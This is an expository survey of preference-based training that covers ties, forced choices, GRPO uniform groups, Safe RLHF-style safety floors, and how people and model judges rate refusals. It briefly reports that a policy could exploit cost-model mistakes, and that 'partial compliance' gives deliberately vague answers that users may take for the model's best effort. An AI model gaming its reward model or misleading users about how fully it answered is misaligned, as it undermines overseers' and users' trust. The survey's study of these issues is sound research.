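Model judges may have no way to report that both responses are bad. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 5,103 battles between search systems. People called 20.5 percent of them ties and said that both answers were bad in another 11.4 percent. GPT-4.1 then judged the same battles with a prompt that allowed only A, B or a tie. The prompt also instructed it to begin by "explaining why each answer correctly answers the user question", which makes little sense when neither does. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25 percent of the battles ties, so in at least 27 percent of all battles it must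 have named a winner where people had named none.

In the same study, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues scored each answer separately by how many important facts it contained. These scores could show that both answers were poor. But the researchers used only the difference between the two scores to predict the vote, and left the "both bad" battles out of their main comparison of score differences.

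Some model judges declare ties more often than people do. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people judged 14 to 18 percent of comparisons between arguments to be ties, while some combinations of model and prompt produced ties in more than 60 percent. Larger models tied less often. The rate of ties also depends on whether the judge scores responses separately or compares them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses one at a time used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in 66.5 percent of pairs. When it compared two responses directly, it tied only 3.9 percent. On the pairs where the separate scores tied but a reference standard favored one response, the direct comparison nearly always picked a winner and was right 78.5 percent of the time.

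Separate scores and direct comparisons lose different information. Two scores of 9 don't show which response is better, but they do distinguish the pair from one that got two scores of 2. A direct comparison usually identifies the better response, but it doesn't show whether both are good or both are bad.

### Forced choices and indecision

Many datasets don't allow ties, so a rater who can't decide still has to pick a winner. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this choice is then recorded as if it counted as much as a firm judgment. They distinguish two reasons for indecision. A person asked whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich is indifferent, because nothing important favors either option. Someone who must choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers is in conflict, because strong reasons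 favor both.

Their model adds up the evidence for each option separately. Suppose a rater cares equally about safety and clarity. One response is much safer and the other is much clearer, so each side has evidence of 0.4. In another pair, the responses differ only in punctuation, and each side has evidence of 0.01. The total evidence is 0.8 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, but the net evidence is zero in both. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the net evidence, so it predicts an even split for both pairs. If each pair gets only one label, the developer records a win for one response in either case.

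People seem to experience this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si reanalyzed interviews in which 20 people decided who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or expressing discomfort. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

To see how much harm forced choices do, Flanigan and Si simulated people who had to choose between candidates with five features. A learning program estimated how much each person cared about each feature, assuming they chose as Bradley–Terry predicts. But when undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their top priority or favored the candidate most like themselves. The program's estimates were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error.

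On average, decisions based on these estimates lost at most 2.6 percent of the available value. The worst single decisions lost 17 to 39 percent, and favoring similar candidates did the most damage. Unlike coin flips, which tend to average out over many labels, a consistent way of breaking ties creates a bias that remains, so collecting more forced choices can make a developer more confident in a biased estimate.

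Letting people report indecision helped the program learn faster. In one setting with moderate indecision, its error after 100 questions was 0.014 out of a maximum of 2. Forcing people to choose gave an error of 0.16, even when they resolved their indecision exactly as the program assumed. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. Having people say why they were undecided made almost no difference.

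The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, and the program chose the most informative questions. Real raters might press "can't decide" to save effort, and the questions in most preference datasets aren't chosen this way. The button also wouldn't show how good the responses are, because a rater can be just as undecided between two excellent responses as between two useless ones.

### Groups that are all right or all wrong

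Group-relative training can lose the level even when a program has measured it, because a group gives no signal when its answers all score 1 (right) or all score 0 (wrong). For a model that solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent attempts is uniform in this way with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If a model had a 25 percent chance of solving each problem, 32 percent of its groups of four responses would be uniform, meaning all correct or all incorrect. In practice, uniform groups are more common because some problems are trivial for a model and others are impossible. If half the problems are trivial and half are impossible, the average success rate is 50 percent and every group is uniform. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving each problem would have the same average, but only 12.5 percent of its groups would be uniform.

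In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school math problems and measured how often its responses to the same problem were all right or all wrong. Of 800 groups of four responses in one training run, 54.75 percent were all wrong and 14.5 percent were all right, so the model learned nothing from more than two thirds of the groups.

Their remedy is to subtract a fixed standard in place of the group's average. Each response gets

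A = 2r − 1,

so a right answer always earns +1 and a wrong one −1. When all four answers are wrong, training makes each of them less likely, and on average this raises the chance that at least one of the next four attempts succeeds.

| Training method | Accuracy, groups of 4 | Accuracy, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Group-relative advantage | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed standard, 2r − 1 | 73.8% | 85.8% |

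The untrained model scored 25.5 percent, so group-relative training in groups of four barely helped. Most of the gap disappeared with groups of eight, which are less often uniform but require twice as many responses per problem. A method called DAPO instead discards uniform groups and samples again until the answers differ. Nie and colleagues didn't directly compare their remedy with this one.

The fixed standard and the group-relative method share the same goal, since both push the model toward more right answers on average. The fixed standard pushes harder, and because all methods used the same learning rate, this could explain part of the gap. But another method, which pushed less hard on average than the group-relative one and still learned from uniform groups, reached 45.9 percent in groups of four. This supports the view that learning from uniform groups itself makes a difference.

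Rewarding every right answer may not help much once the model already gets a problem right every time. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models only on math problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. One of their methods adds imaginary zeros to the group's rewards. With eight right answers and two zeros, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = +0.5. Another method has the model write two wrong answers on purpose, so that the right ones score above the group's average.

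| Training method | Average score, 1.7B model | Average score, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two imaginary zeros | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Three imaginary zeros | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The imaginary zeros helped the smaller model but left the larger one worse off than ordinary GRPO did, while the wrong answers helped both. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from seeing informative mistakes, and that a larger training signal isn't enough by itself. This is consistent with the result of Nie and colleagues, because most of their uniform groups contained only wrong answers. A fixed standard may therefore be most useful when the model keeps failing, and comparison with a real mistake may be more useful when it keeps succeeding.

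### Whether good pairs teach more than bad ones

A model can learn more from a pair of responses scoring 9 and 7 than from a pair scoring 4 and 2, even though the difference is the same. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses from 0 to 9, then built sets of pairs with the same mix of score differences. The preferred responses scored at least 8 in one set and at most 6 in another. After direct preference optimization, the model trained on the high-scoring set did an average of 9.35 points better over six benchmarks than the model trained on the low-scoring set.

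In an appendix to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Pang, Zhu and colleagues report little difference between training on pairs of good responses and training on pairs of bad ones. They trained two models on 2,000 pairs of high-scoring responses and, separately, on 2,000 pairs of low-scoring ones. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures wins against GPT-4-Turbo, the high-scoring pairs gave slightly better results for one model and slightly worse results for the other.

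| | He and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in each set | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Score difference within a pair | Same mix in every set | Always zero |
| Starting model | Tulu-3-8B | Llama-3-8B; Mistral-7B |
| Test | Six benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
| Advantage of good pairs | +9.35 points | −0.20; +0.93 points |

The score differences probably explain most of the disagreement. Pang and colleagues chose pairs with identical scores to isolate the effect of absolute quality. But when two responses are equally good, the choice of a winner is close to arbitrary. Direct preference optimization learns from the contrast between winner and loser, so the model had little to learn from either set. Llama-3-8B scored lower after training on either set (2.68 and 2.88 percent) than before (3.73 percent). The experiment shows that quality can't make up for a missing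 contrast, but it doesn't test whether quality matters when there is a contrast.

He and colleagues did test this, and their result is the better guide for assembling training data, but it has other possible explanations. Prompts on which no response scores above 6 are likely to be harder or less clear, so the sets may differ in their prompts as well as their responses. Scores may also be less reliable at the low end, and a two-point gap there may not represent the same difference in quality as one higher on the scale.

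The size of the gain also depends on what a developer would otherwise use. The 9.35 points are the difference between a set of good pairs and a set of poor ones. When He and colleagues improved a mixed dataset of 14,000 pairs step by step, requiring higher scores raised the average by about 1.4 points, from 42.60 to 43.96. They could select pairs this way only because the judge had scored every response. A dataset that records only the winners doesn't show which pairs are good and which are bad.

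## Minimum standards and the choice to reject every response

Preference data would separate good pairs from bad ones if raters could also reject both responses, a choice called the outside option. This differs from a refusal by the model, which is itself a response that raters can reject. A developer can use the outside option to set a minimum standard that a response must meet however bad the alternatives are.

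Defenders of comparison can argue that a minimum standard needs no absolute scale, because a rater who rejects a response is comparing it with whatever they would rather have. If so, the standard needs only one more comparison. People who want to measure quality may instead see the need for a minimum standard as proof that comparisons aren't enough.

### A choice model with a fixed zero

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, adapt the economist Daniel McFadden's model of how people choose from a set of options. A rater sees J responses to a prompt x and either picks one or rejects them all. The rater's judgment contains the same kind of random error as in the derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula. Let response i have the value v_i, and let C(x) be the value of rejecting everything. Then

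P(pick i) = e^(v_i) / (e^(C(x)) + e^(v_1) + … + e^(v_J)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(C(x)), and writing r_i for v_i − C(x), gives

P(pick i) = e^(r_i) / (1 + e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_J)),

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_J)).

Rejecting everything now has a score of 0, and the 1 in the denominator is e^0. Adding a constant to every response's score would change the predicted share of rejections, so the data determine the scores completely:

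r_i = log(P(pick i) / P(reject all)).

A response has a positive score if more raters pick it than reject the whole set. The scores can therefore distinguish two pairs with the same gap, such as one where both responses score above zero and one where both score below it.

| | Scores 1 and 0.5 | Scores −2 and −2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better response | 51% | 11% |
| Pick the worse response | 31% | 7% |
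| Reject both | 19% | 82% |

For both pairs, 62 percent of the raters who pick a response choose the better one, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The results differ only in how often raters reject both responses.

In the sweater example, a developer couldn't tell from a million ordinary votes whether the responses were worth 8 and 7 or −7 and −8. With an outside option, about 1 rater in 4,000 would reject both responses in the good pair, and about 1 in 800 would choose either response in the bad pair. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a single vote for either response makes the good pair about 800 times as likely as the bad one. Measuring how bad the bad pair is would take far more votes, because the estimate depends on the few raters who don't reject it.

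The model underestimates how often raters will reject a set of similar responses. It predicts that 88 percent of raters will reject a response with a score of −2 if they see it alone, but that only 42 percent will reject a set of ten copies, because it gives each copy its own random error and therefore another chance to please the rater. Rho and Lee consider the approximation tolerable for their purposes but say that related responses call for a richer model of the errors.

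### Rejections that never reach the reward model

Developers sometimes collect rejections and then leave them out of training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which annotators chose among six strengths of preference, with no option for a tie, and a seventh label, "Neither response is valid". The guidelines reserved the seventh label for "egregious issues". In their example, the question was what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the two responses gave 8 pm and 10 pm. The right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

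Wang and colleagues say only that they excluded these labels from the data, though Rho and Lee describe this as dropping whole samples. Three to five annotators judged each pair, so a pair that one of them rejected could have stayed in the dataset as an ordinary preference. The dataset still had some information about how good each response was, because the annotators had also rated its helpfulness on a five-point scale. But the Bradley–Terry models that Wang and colleagues trained on the preferences could not learn from the rejections.

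Discarding every rejection removes the zero, but discarding only some of them also distorts the result. Rho and Lee warn developers not to balance the number of rejections and picks, because doing so moves the zero. Suppose a developer keeps one rejection in ten from the pair with scores of −2 and −2.5. This adds log(10), or 2.3, to both scores. The scores become 0.3 and −0.2, so the better response now looks acceptable.

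A label can also mix rejection with other judgments. In a human check of model answers, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gives annotators a tie button and a button marked "Both bad / cannot judge". An annotator who presses the second button may have found both answers wrong or been unable to tell. A developer who treated every such label as a rejection would count annotators' uncertainty against the responses.

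### Picking the best of many responses

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If all N are bad, the user gets the least bad one. If a score of zero marks the minimum acceptable quality, the system can withhold the top response when its score is negative, and perhaps pass the question to a person.

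This check fails when the reward model overrates a bad response. Rho and Lee call it a false acceptance when the winner's estimated score is positive but its true score is negative. They argue that false acceptances become more likely as N grows on hard prompts, for which the language model rarely writes an acceptable response. Each additional bad response is another one the reward model might overrate, and adding it doesn't correct an earlier error.

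The additional response might also be good, so the argument holds only up to a point. Suppose 2 percent of the model's responses are good, 5 percent are bad but receive a positive score, and the good ones always score highest. A false acceptance then requires at least one overrated response and no good ones:

P(false acceptance) = 0.98^N − 0.93^N.

The probability is 5 percent for a single response, peaks at 44 percent for 24 responses and drops to 13 percent for 100. If the bad responses that the reward model overrates score higher than the good ones, however, the probability is 1 − 0.95^N, which never falls and reaches 99 percent for 100 responses. Rho and Lee limit their claim to cases where N is not too large. For larger N, the outcome depends on which of these two groups scores higher.

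More false acceptances don't necessarily mean worse answers. In the version where good responses always score highest, the chance that the winner is bad falls from 98 percent with one response to 62 percent with 24. More samples therefore leave the user better off, even though they make a positive score less trustworthy.

Rho and Lee found this pattern in an experiment. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true score of the winners improved, but false acceptances rose from 104 to 210. To fix this, they split the 32 responses into two batches of 16 and stop after the first batch if its best response clears a threshold. The threshold rises from 0.599 after 16 responses to 0.748 after 32. They set each threshold so that the best of N responses to a hard prompt clears it only as often as a single response scores above 0. If 10 percent of single responses score above 0, the threshold for 16 responses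 must be high enough that only about one response in 150 exceeds it.

| Method | Bad responses accepted | Good responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 210 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 548 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of 0 | 225 | 73 |

The rising threshold cut false acceptances by 70 percent, but the system also withheld 474 more good responses, about three for every bad one it stopped. That may be worthwhile for medical questions but not for movie recommendations. With a threshold of 0, the method was about 22 percent faster than best-of-32 but no more reliable.

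The evidence comes from a very small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, which continued movie reviews. A sentiment detection program scored how positive each continuation was, from −1 to 1, and Rho and Lee added random errors to the scores to simulate raters instead of using people. Rejecting both continuations always scored 0, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can learn a standard that varies between prompts. Rho and Lee report testing 1,000 prompts, but the counts in their results table add up to 2,000, so the rate of false acceptances is uncertain.

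### Rewarding an answer for being less wrong

Training can have the same problem as best-of-N. In the bad sweater pair, for example, GRPO makes the boiling-wash response more likely because its reward is above the group's average.

A wrong answer can get a positive advantage when wrong answers earn different rewards, but not when every right answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, because then a wrong answer never beats the group average. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training a model to check solutions to programming problems. The model saw one correct and one incorrect solution and rated each from −2 to 2. It rated the correct one −1 and the incorrect one 1, which earned a reward of −1. The average reward in its group was −1.125, so GRPO gave this wrong verdict an advantage of +0.125. In one batch early in training, 18 percent of all attempts were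 failures with a positive advantage.

CoRPO, short for Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization, puts a lower limit on the number that it subtracts:

A_i = r_i − max(t, mean(r_1, …, r_G)),

where t is the lowest reward that counts as correct. With t = 0, the wrong verdict gets −1 in place of +0.125. The boiling wash and the bleach get −7 and −8, so training discourages both. The good sweater responses still get +0.5 and −0.5, because their average is above the threshold. CoRPO thus differs from the fixed standard that Nie and colleagues used, since it goes back to comparing responses with each other once the group is good enough.

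The change is smaller than it looks from these numbers. If every group for a prompt has an average below t, CoRPO always subtracts t, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected direction of training. If the boiling wash and the bleach were the only responses the model could give, their probabilities would still have to add up to 1, and the model would still learn to recommend the boiling wash. Penalizing both can help only if the model can also give a better response.

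Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to check either programming or mathematics solutions, then tested it on both subjects. The table shows its average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Programming | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
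| Mathematics | Programming | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Models trained with CoRPO did slightly worse than those trained with GRPO on the subject they trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO teaches more general reasoning, but the test sets contained only 196 programming problems and 157 mathematics problems. After training on programming, the model solved 90.1 percent of the mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts with CoRPO and 88.8 percent with GRPO, a difference of about two problems. The results show that a floor does little harm in this setting, but they are weak evidence that it improves the model.

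The threshold was easy to choose here because a verdict is either right or wrong. When a language model grades essays from 0 to 10, it is less clear which grade should count as acceptable. Garg and colleagues call the choice "inherently open" and suggest considering both the grade that a correct answer should earn and the average reward on problems of medium difficulty. But that average depends on the ability of the model being trained, so a developer who follows the advice would set a lower threshold for a weaker model.

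### Floors as limits on training

A developer can also make the minimum standard a separate condition instead of part of the reward, so that training maximizes helpfulness only among policies that meet it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced this approach to training language models on human preferences. Raters compared each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They also checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe or unsafe, so they could label both responses in a pair unsafe.

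From the harm labels, Dai and colleagues trained a model that gives each response a cost C(y). They defined its zero by imagining a borderline response, y₀, that is exactly between safe and unsafe. An unsafe label then counts as a judgment that y is more harmful than y₀, and a safe label as the reverse:

P(y is more harmful than y₀) = σ(C(y) − C(y₀)) = σ(C(y)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with one hypothetical response added, so the minimum standard is again a comparison. Dai and colleagues also tried using only a classifier trained to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, but this reduced harm much less. The safety labels set the zero point, and the comparisons showed which responses were more harmful than others.

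Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but this was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Their method, Safe RLHF, subtracts a penalty of λ times the average cost from the reward and raises λ when the average is above the limit. This is a zero-sum game between the policy and λ, not between responses. Their updates can oscillate without converging, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a way to dampen the oscillations. After three rounds of Safe RLHF with newly collected attack prompts, the share of responses that raters considered harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent.

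A limit on average cost lets very safe responses make up for unsafe ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". Suppose the limit is zero and a policy gives one safe response with a cost of −10 and one unsafe response with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy passes. That result depends on how far below zero the cost model scores the safe response. An average limit therefore requires the size of each cost to be meaningful, while a limit on each response only requires zero to separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

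Their method, RePO, penalizes the average of max(C(y), 0). The response with a cost of −10 now contributes 0 and can't offset the other response's cost, and the average can reach 0 only if no response is unsafe. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
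| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below 0 even though almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe. RePO produced fewer unsafe responses according to both the cost model and GPT-4, and the reward model rated its responses as more helpful. But GPT-4 accepted far fewer responses as safe than the cost model did. Part of this gap may come from the prompts, since GPT-4 judged responses to a largely different set. The cost model had also supplied the training signal, so a policy could have learned to exploit its mistakes.

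Later methods make the limit stricter in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high confidence that the trained model meets the limit, which Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee, but the limit still applies to average cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead sort the costs of two policies and compare them position by position, much as Balinski and Laraki compared sorted grades. If a reference policy's four responses cost −4, −1, 2 and 6 and the new policy's cost −5, −3, 0 and 5, the new policy is safer because its cost is lower at every position.

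Their training objective is weaker than this test. It adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a target, but it ignores positions where the costs have risen. Suppose the new policy's costs are −50, −1, 2 and 9. The best response has improved by 46 points, which averages 11.5 over the four responses. This exceeds the target of 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst response has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the most harmful responses more weight.

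In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 93 percent of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. Of the seven ways of weighting the positions, five did better, with 94 to 97 percent, and two did worse, with 88 and 92 percent. The weighting that counts only the most harmful responses reached 97 percent, but the reward model scored its responses as less helpful than Safe RLHF's. Only 55 percent of the reference policy's responses were safe, so merely improving on it would be a low standard.

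Other methods apply the floor when the model responds, without changing its weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves Safe RLHF's trade-off between reward and cost to this stage. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximizes one reward while keeping others above set thresholds. It draws on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough without searching for the best. With these methods, a developer could give a medical service a stricter floor than a writing tool without training two models.

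### The choice of benchmark

All of these methods define their zero by comparison with a benchmark. The benchmark is the option to reject everything in Rho and Lee's model, an imaginary borderline response in Safe RLHF, and another policy in Chittepu and colleagues' method. The philosopher John Broome defended the general idea in a 1993 essay, *Goodness Is Reducible to Betterness*. On this view, once we know what is better than what, there is nothing more to know about what is good. To call something good is to say it is better than some benchmark. For example, the advice to blot the stain is good because blotting is better than leaving the stain in place.

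Defenders of comparison are therefore right that a minimum standard doesn't require a different kind of scale. The win-rate theorem allows for such a standard, because a developer can use "no answer" as the anchor and count how often raters prefer the model's response. The boiling-wash response would win almost none of these comparisons, but ordinary preference data don't include them.

Broome's view also leaves open which benchmark a developer should use. Suppose a response that sends the user to a dry cleaner is worth 3. It is good compared with no answer, worth 0, and bad compared with an expert's advice, worth 6. If the benchmark is a model that always recommends bleach, even the response recommending a boiling wash is good.

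The methods differ in who sets the minimum standard. Rho and Lee's raters each apply their own, Nvidia wrote guidelines for its annotators, and Garg and colleagues chose a number. When a system can act on a rejection, the best standard is arguably the value of what would happen if the response were withheld. If a human agent could give the user an answer worth 5, the system should withhold a response worth 3. If nobody is available, it should send the response, which is better than nothing.

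The standard may also change with the prompt. Rho and Lee consider this reasonable, since people demand more precision from a factual answer than from a poem. Suppose raters reject factual answers worth less than 5 and poems worth less than 1. They will reject a factual answer worth 4 and accept a poem worth 2, although the factual answer does more for the user. Rho and Lee's method estimates only the difference between a response's value and the standard for its prompt. A score of −1 could mean that the answer was poor or that the raters were strict, so a developer can't use such scores to decide on which kind of prompt the model most needs to improve.

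Using "no answer" as the benchmark for every prompt would avoid this, but raters would have to be told to apply it. A rater who chooses "both are bad" may mean that the user would be better off with no answer, or only that the rater expected more. Chen and colleagues found that voters' standards rose, which suggests that many people mean the latter.

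## Refusal as one of the responses compared

Raters who can't reject every response can still vote against answering if one of the responses they compare is a refusal. A refusal counts like any other response in the preference game, so a developer can use ordinary comparisons to train a model to refuse, provided raters prefer the refusal to the alternatives.

### A game with two harmful responses and a refusal

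Suppose a model can respond to the sweater question with the boiling wash, the bleach or "I can't help with that." Raters judge the responses only by reading them. Most know little about wool and find any advice more useful than none. The table shows how often they prefer the response on the left to the one at the top.

| | Boiling wash | Bleach | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling wash | 50% | 73% | 70% |
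| Bleach | 27% | 50% | 60% |
| Refusal | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The Nash policy has the highest worst-case win rate. A policy that always recommends the boiling wash wins at least 50 percent of the time against any opponent. One that always recommends bleach may win only 27 percent of the time, and one that always refuses may win only 30 percent. Mixing responses doesn't help, because any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to the boiling wash more than half the time. The Nash policy therefore recommends the boiling wash every time.

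Now suppose that the raters also see a photo of the sweater after each treatment.

| | Boiling wash | Bleach | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling wash | 50% | 73% | 10% |
| Bleach | 27% | 50% | 5% |
| Refusal | 90% | 95% | 50% |

Refusing now has a worst case of 50 percent, compared with 10 and 5 percent for the other two responses, so the Nash policy always refuses. Conventional training with a reward model would also favor the boiling wash in the first case and the refusal in the second. The developer could get the same change without photos by hiring raters who know how to care for wool.

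### When most people gain a little and the rest lose a lot

Even raters who know exactly how a response would affect them don't show by their votes how large the effect is. Suppose 100 patients ask a clinic's chatbot for a fasting diet. For 55 of them, the diet is slightly useful and worth 1. The other 45 have a condition that makes fasting dangerous, so the diet costs them 20. A refusal is worth 0 to everyone. If each patient votes for the response that is better for them, compliance (giving the diet) wins by 55 to 45, but its average value is

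0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 20 = −8.45.

With only these two responses, the Nash policy always gives the diet.

Less reliable voters would produce a better result here. If the patients erred as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the 55 with little at stake would choose the diet only 73 percent of the time, and the other 45 would almost never choose it. The diet would then get about 40 percent of the votes and lose. Gölz and colleagues described this effect.

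Some of the people a response harms may have no part in judging it. If a scammer asks for a fraudulent email and then judges the responses, the email's future victims have no say.

### Human voters and model judges

Votes on Chatbot Arena look more like the first matrix than the second. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used a trained classifier to find refusals in almost 50,000 comparisons. Ethical refusals cited concerns such as harm or illegality, while technical refusals cited a lack of ability or information. Ethical refusals won 8 percent of their comparisons, lost 51 percent and tied 41 percent. Many of the ties probably came from pairs in which both models refused. Against an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4 percent of comparisons and technical ones 13 percent. Pasch suggests that users see a technical refusal as a limitation of the system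 but may feel judged by an ethical one.

Voters were somewhat more accepting of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11 percent of the time on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and 7 percent on the others. Even on requests about illegal activity and hateful requests, they won only 15 and 17 percent of the time, respectively.

In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) used two language models to judge the same pairs. The models' judgments included far fewer ties than people's did, which by itself raises the win rate of every kind of response. The table therefore leaves out ties and shows the approximate share of the remaining comparisons that each kind of response won.

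| Response | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The model judges penalized ethical refusals much less than people did, but not technical ones. After adjusting for factors such as length, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with human voters and 12 points with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by about 20 points with either. Pasch attributes the difference to the judges' safety training, which is plausible, but the study didn't compare models with and without it. A developer who replaced human voters with GPT-4o would penalize ethical refusals less without changing the format of the comparison.

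Neither the voters' judgments nor the language models' judgments show how often a model should refuse. The voters mostly judged answers to their own questions, so they had reason to prefer answers that gave them what they asked for. The language models had learned from developers' policies, which may be too cautious.

### How the model refuses

People's judgments also depend on how a model refuses. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to play users who had either innocent or malicious reasons for the same request. For example, a user might want classic jokes either to put in a coffee-table book or to turn into something offensive. Some responses answered in full, and others refused flatly, explained the refusal or suggested a safer topic. The rest partially complied, which in the paper means giving a general answer without details the user could act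 on.

Participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious, and they liked flat refusals least. Partial compliance was the most popular alternative, lowering positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Zheng and colleagues found that participants in the malicious role reacted more negatively to refusals than those in the innocent role. A developer who trained a model only on users' satisfaction would therefore penalize the most justified refusals most heavily.

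The participants were playing a role, and none of the responses contained harmful material, so their ratings measure how much people who ask such questions like an answer, not how much damage it would do. Partial compliance may also do well because users don't notice it. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, so users may think they got the model's best answer.

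Reward models ranked these responses differently from people. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, along with GPT-4o as a judge. The models often gave partial compliance the lowest score, and several gave flat refusals the highest when the motive was malicious.

Pasch also found that on Chatbot Arena, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised an ethical refusal's chance of winning by about 9 percentage points, perhaps because longer refusals tend to include reasons or alternatives. A refusal's row in the matrix therefore depends on how it is written. If "I can't help with that" became "I'm not sure, but a dry cleaner can treat wool safely", raters might prefer it to the boiling wash even without seeing any photos.

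### Admitting ignorance

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer, which is usually called abstaining. The alternative is a guess that may be wrong. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people judge correct answers, hallucinations (plausible but false answers) and refusals. Each of 599 participants read 18 questions with prepared responses and rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. One group saw no refusals. The other four saw either two or four, with or without a brief explanation (for example, that the system had found conflicting information).

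In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals. They could partly tell hallucinations from correct answers, rating them 0.82 points less accurate on a five-point scale. But hallucinations averaged about 3.1 for accuracy, slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants may therefore have preferred hallucinations to refusals because they thought the hallucinations were probably right, so the result doesn't show that people want answers they know to be false.

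Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. Explanations raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 among participants who saw two, but the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 among those who saw four was too small to rule out chance. Participants rated the accuracy of a system's other answers about the same whether or not it sometimes refused.

Participants' overall ratings of the system didn't differ significantly between the five groups, although people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. So a developer who asked only for an overall rating would miss how much people disliked each refusal.

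Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could teach a model to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that reward models inherit annotators' preference for confident answers over hedged ones. But the participants rated responses one at a time and still didn't put refusals above hallucinations, so comparisons aren't the cause here. To rate refusals higher, they would have needed to know which answers were false, or the consequences of acting on them.

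### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Automatic grading can encourage guessing even when the grader knows the right answer. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

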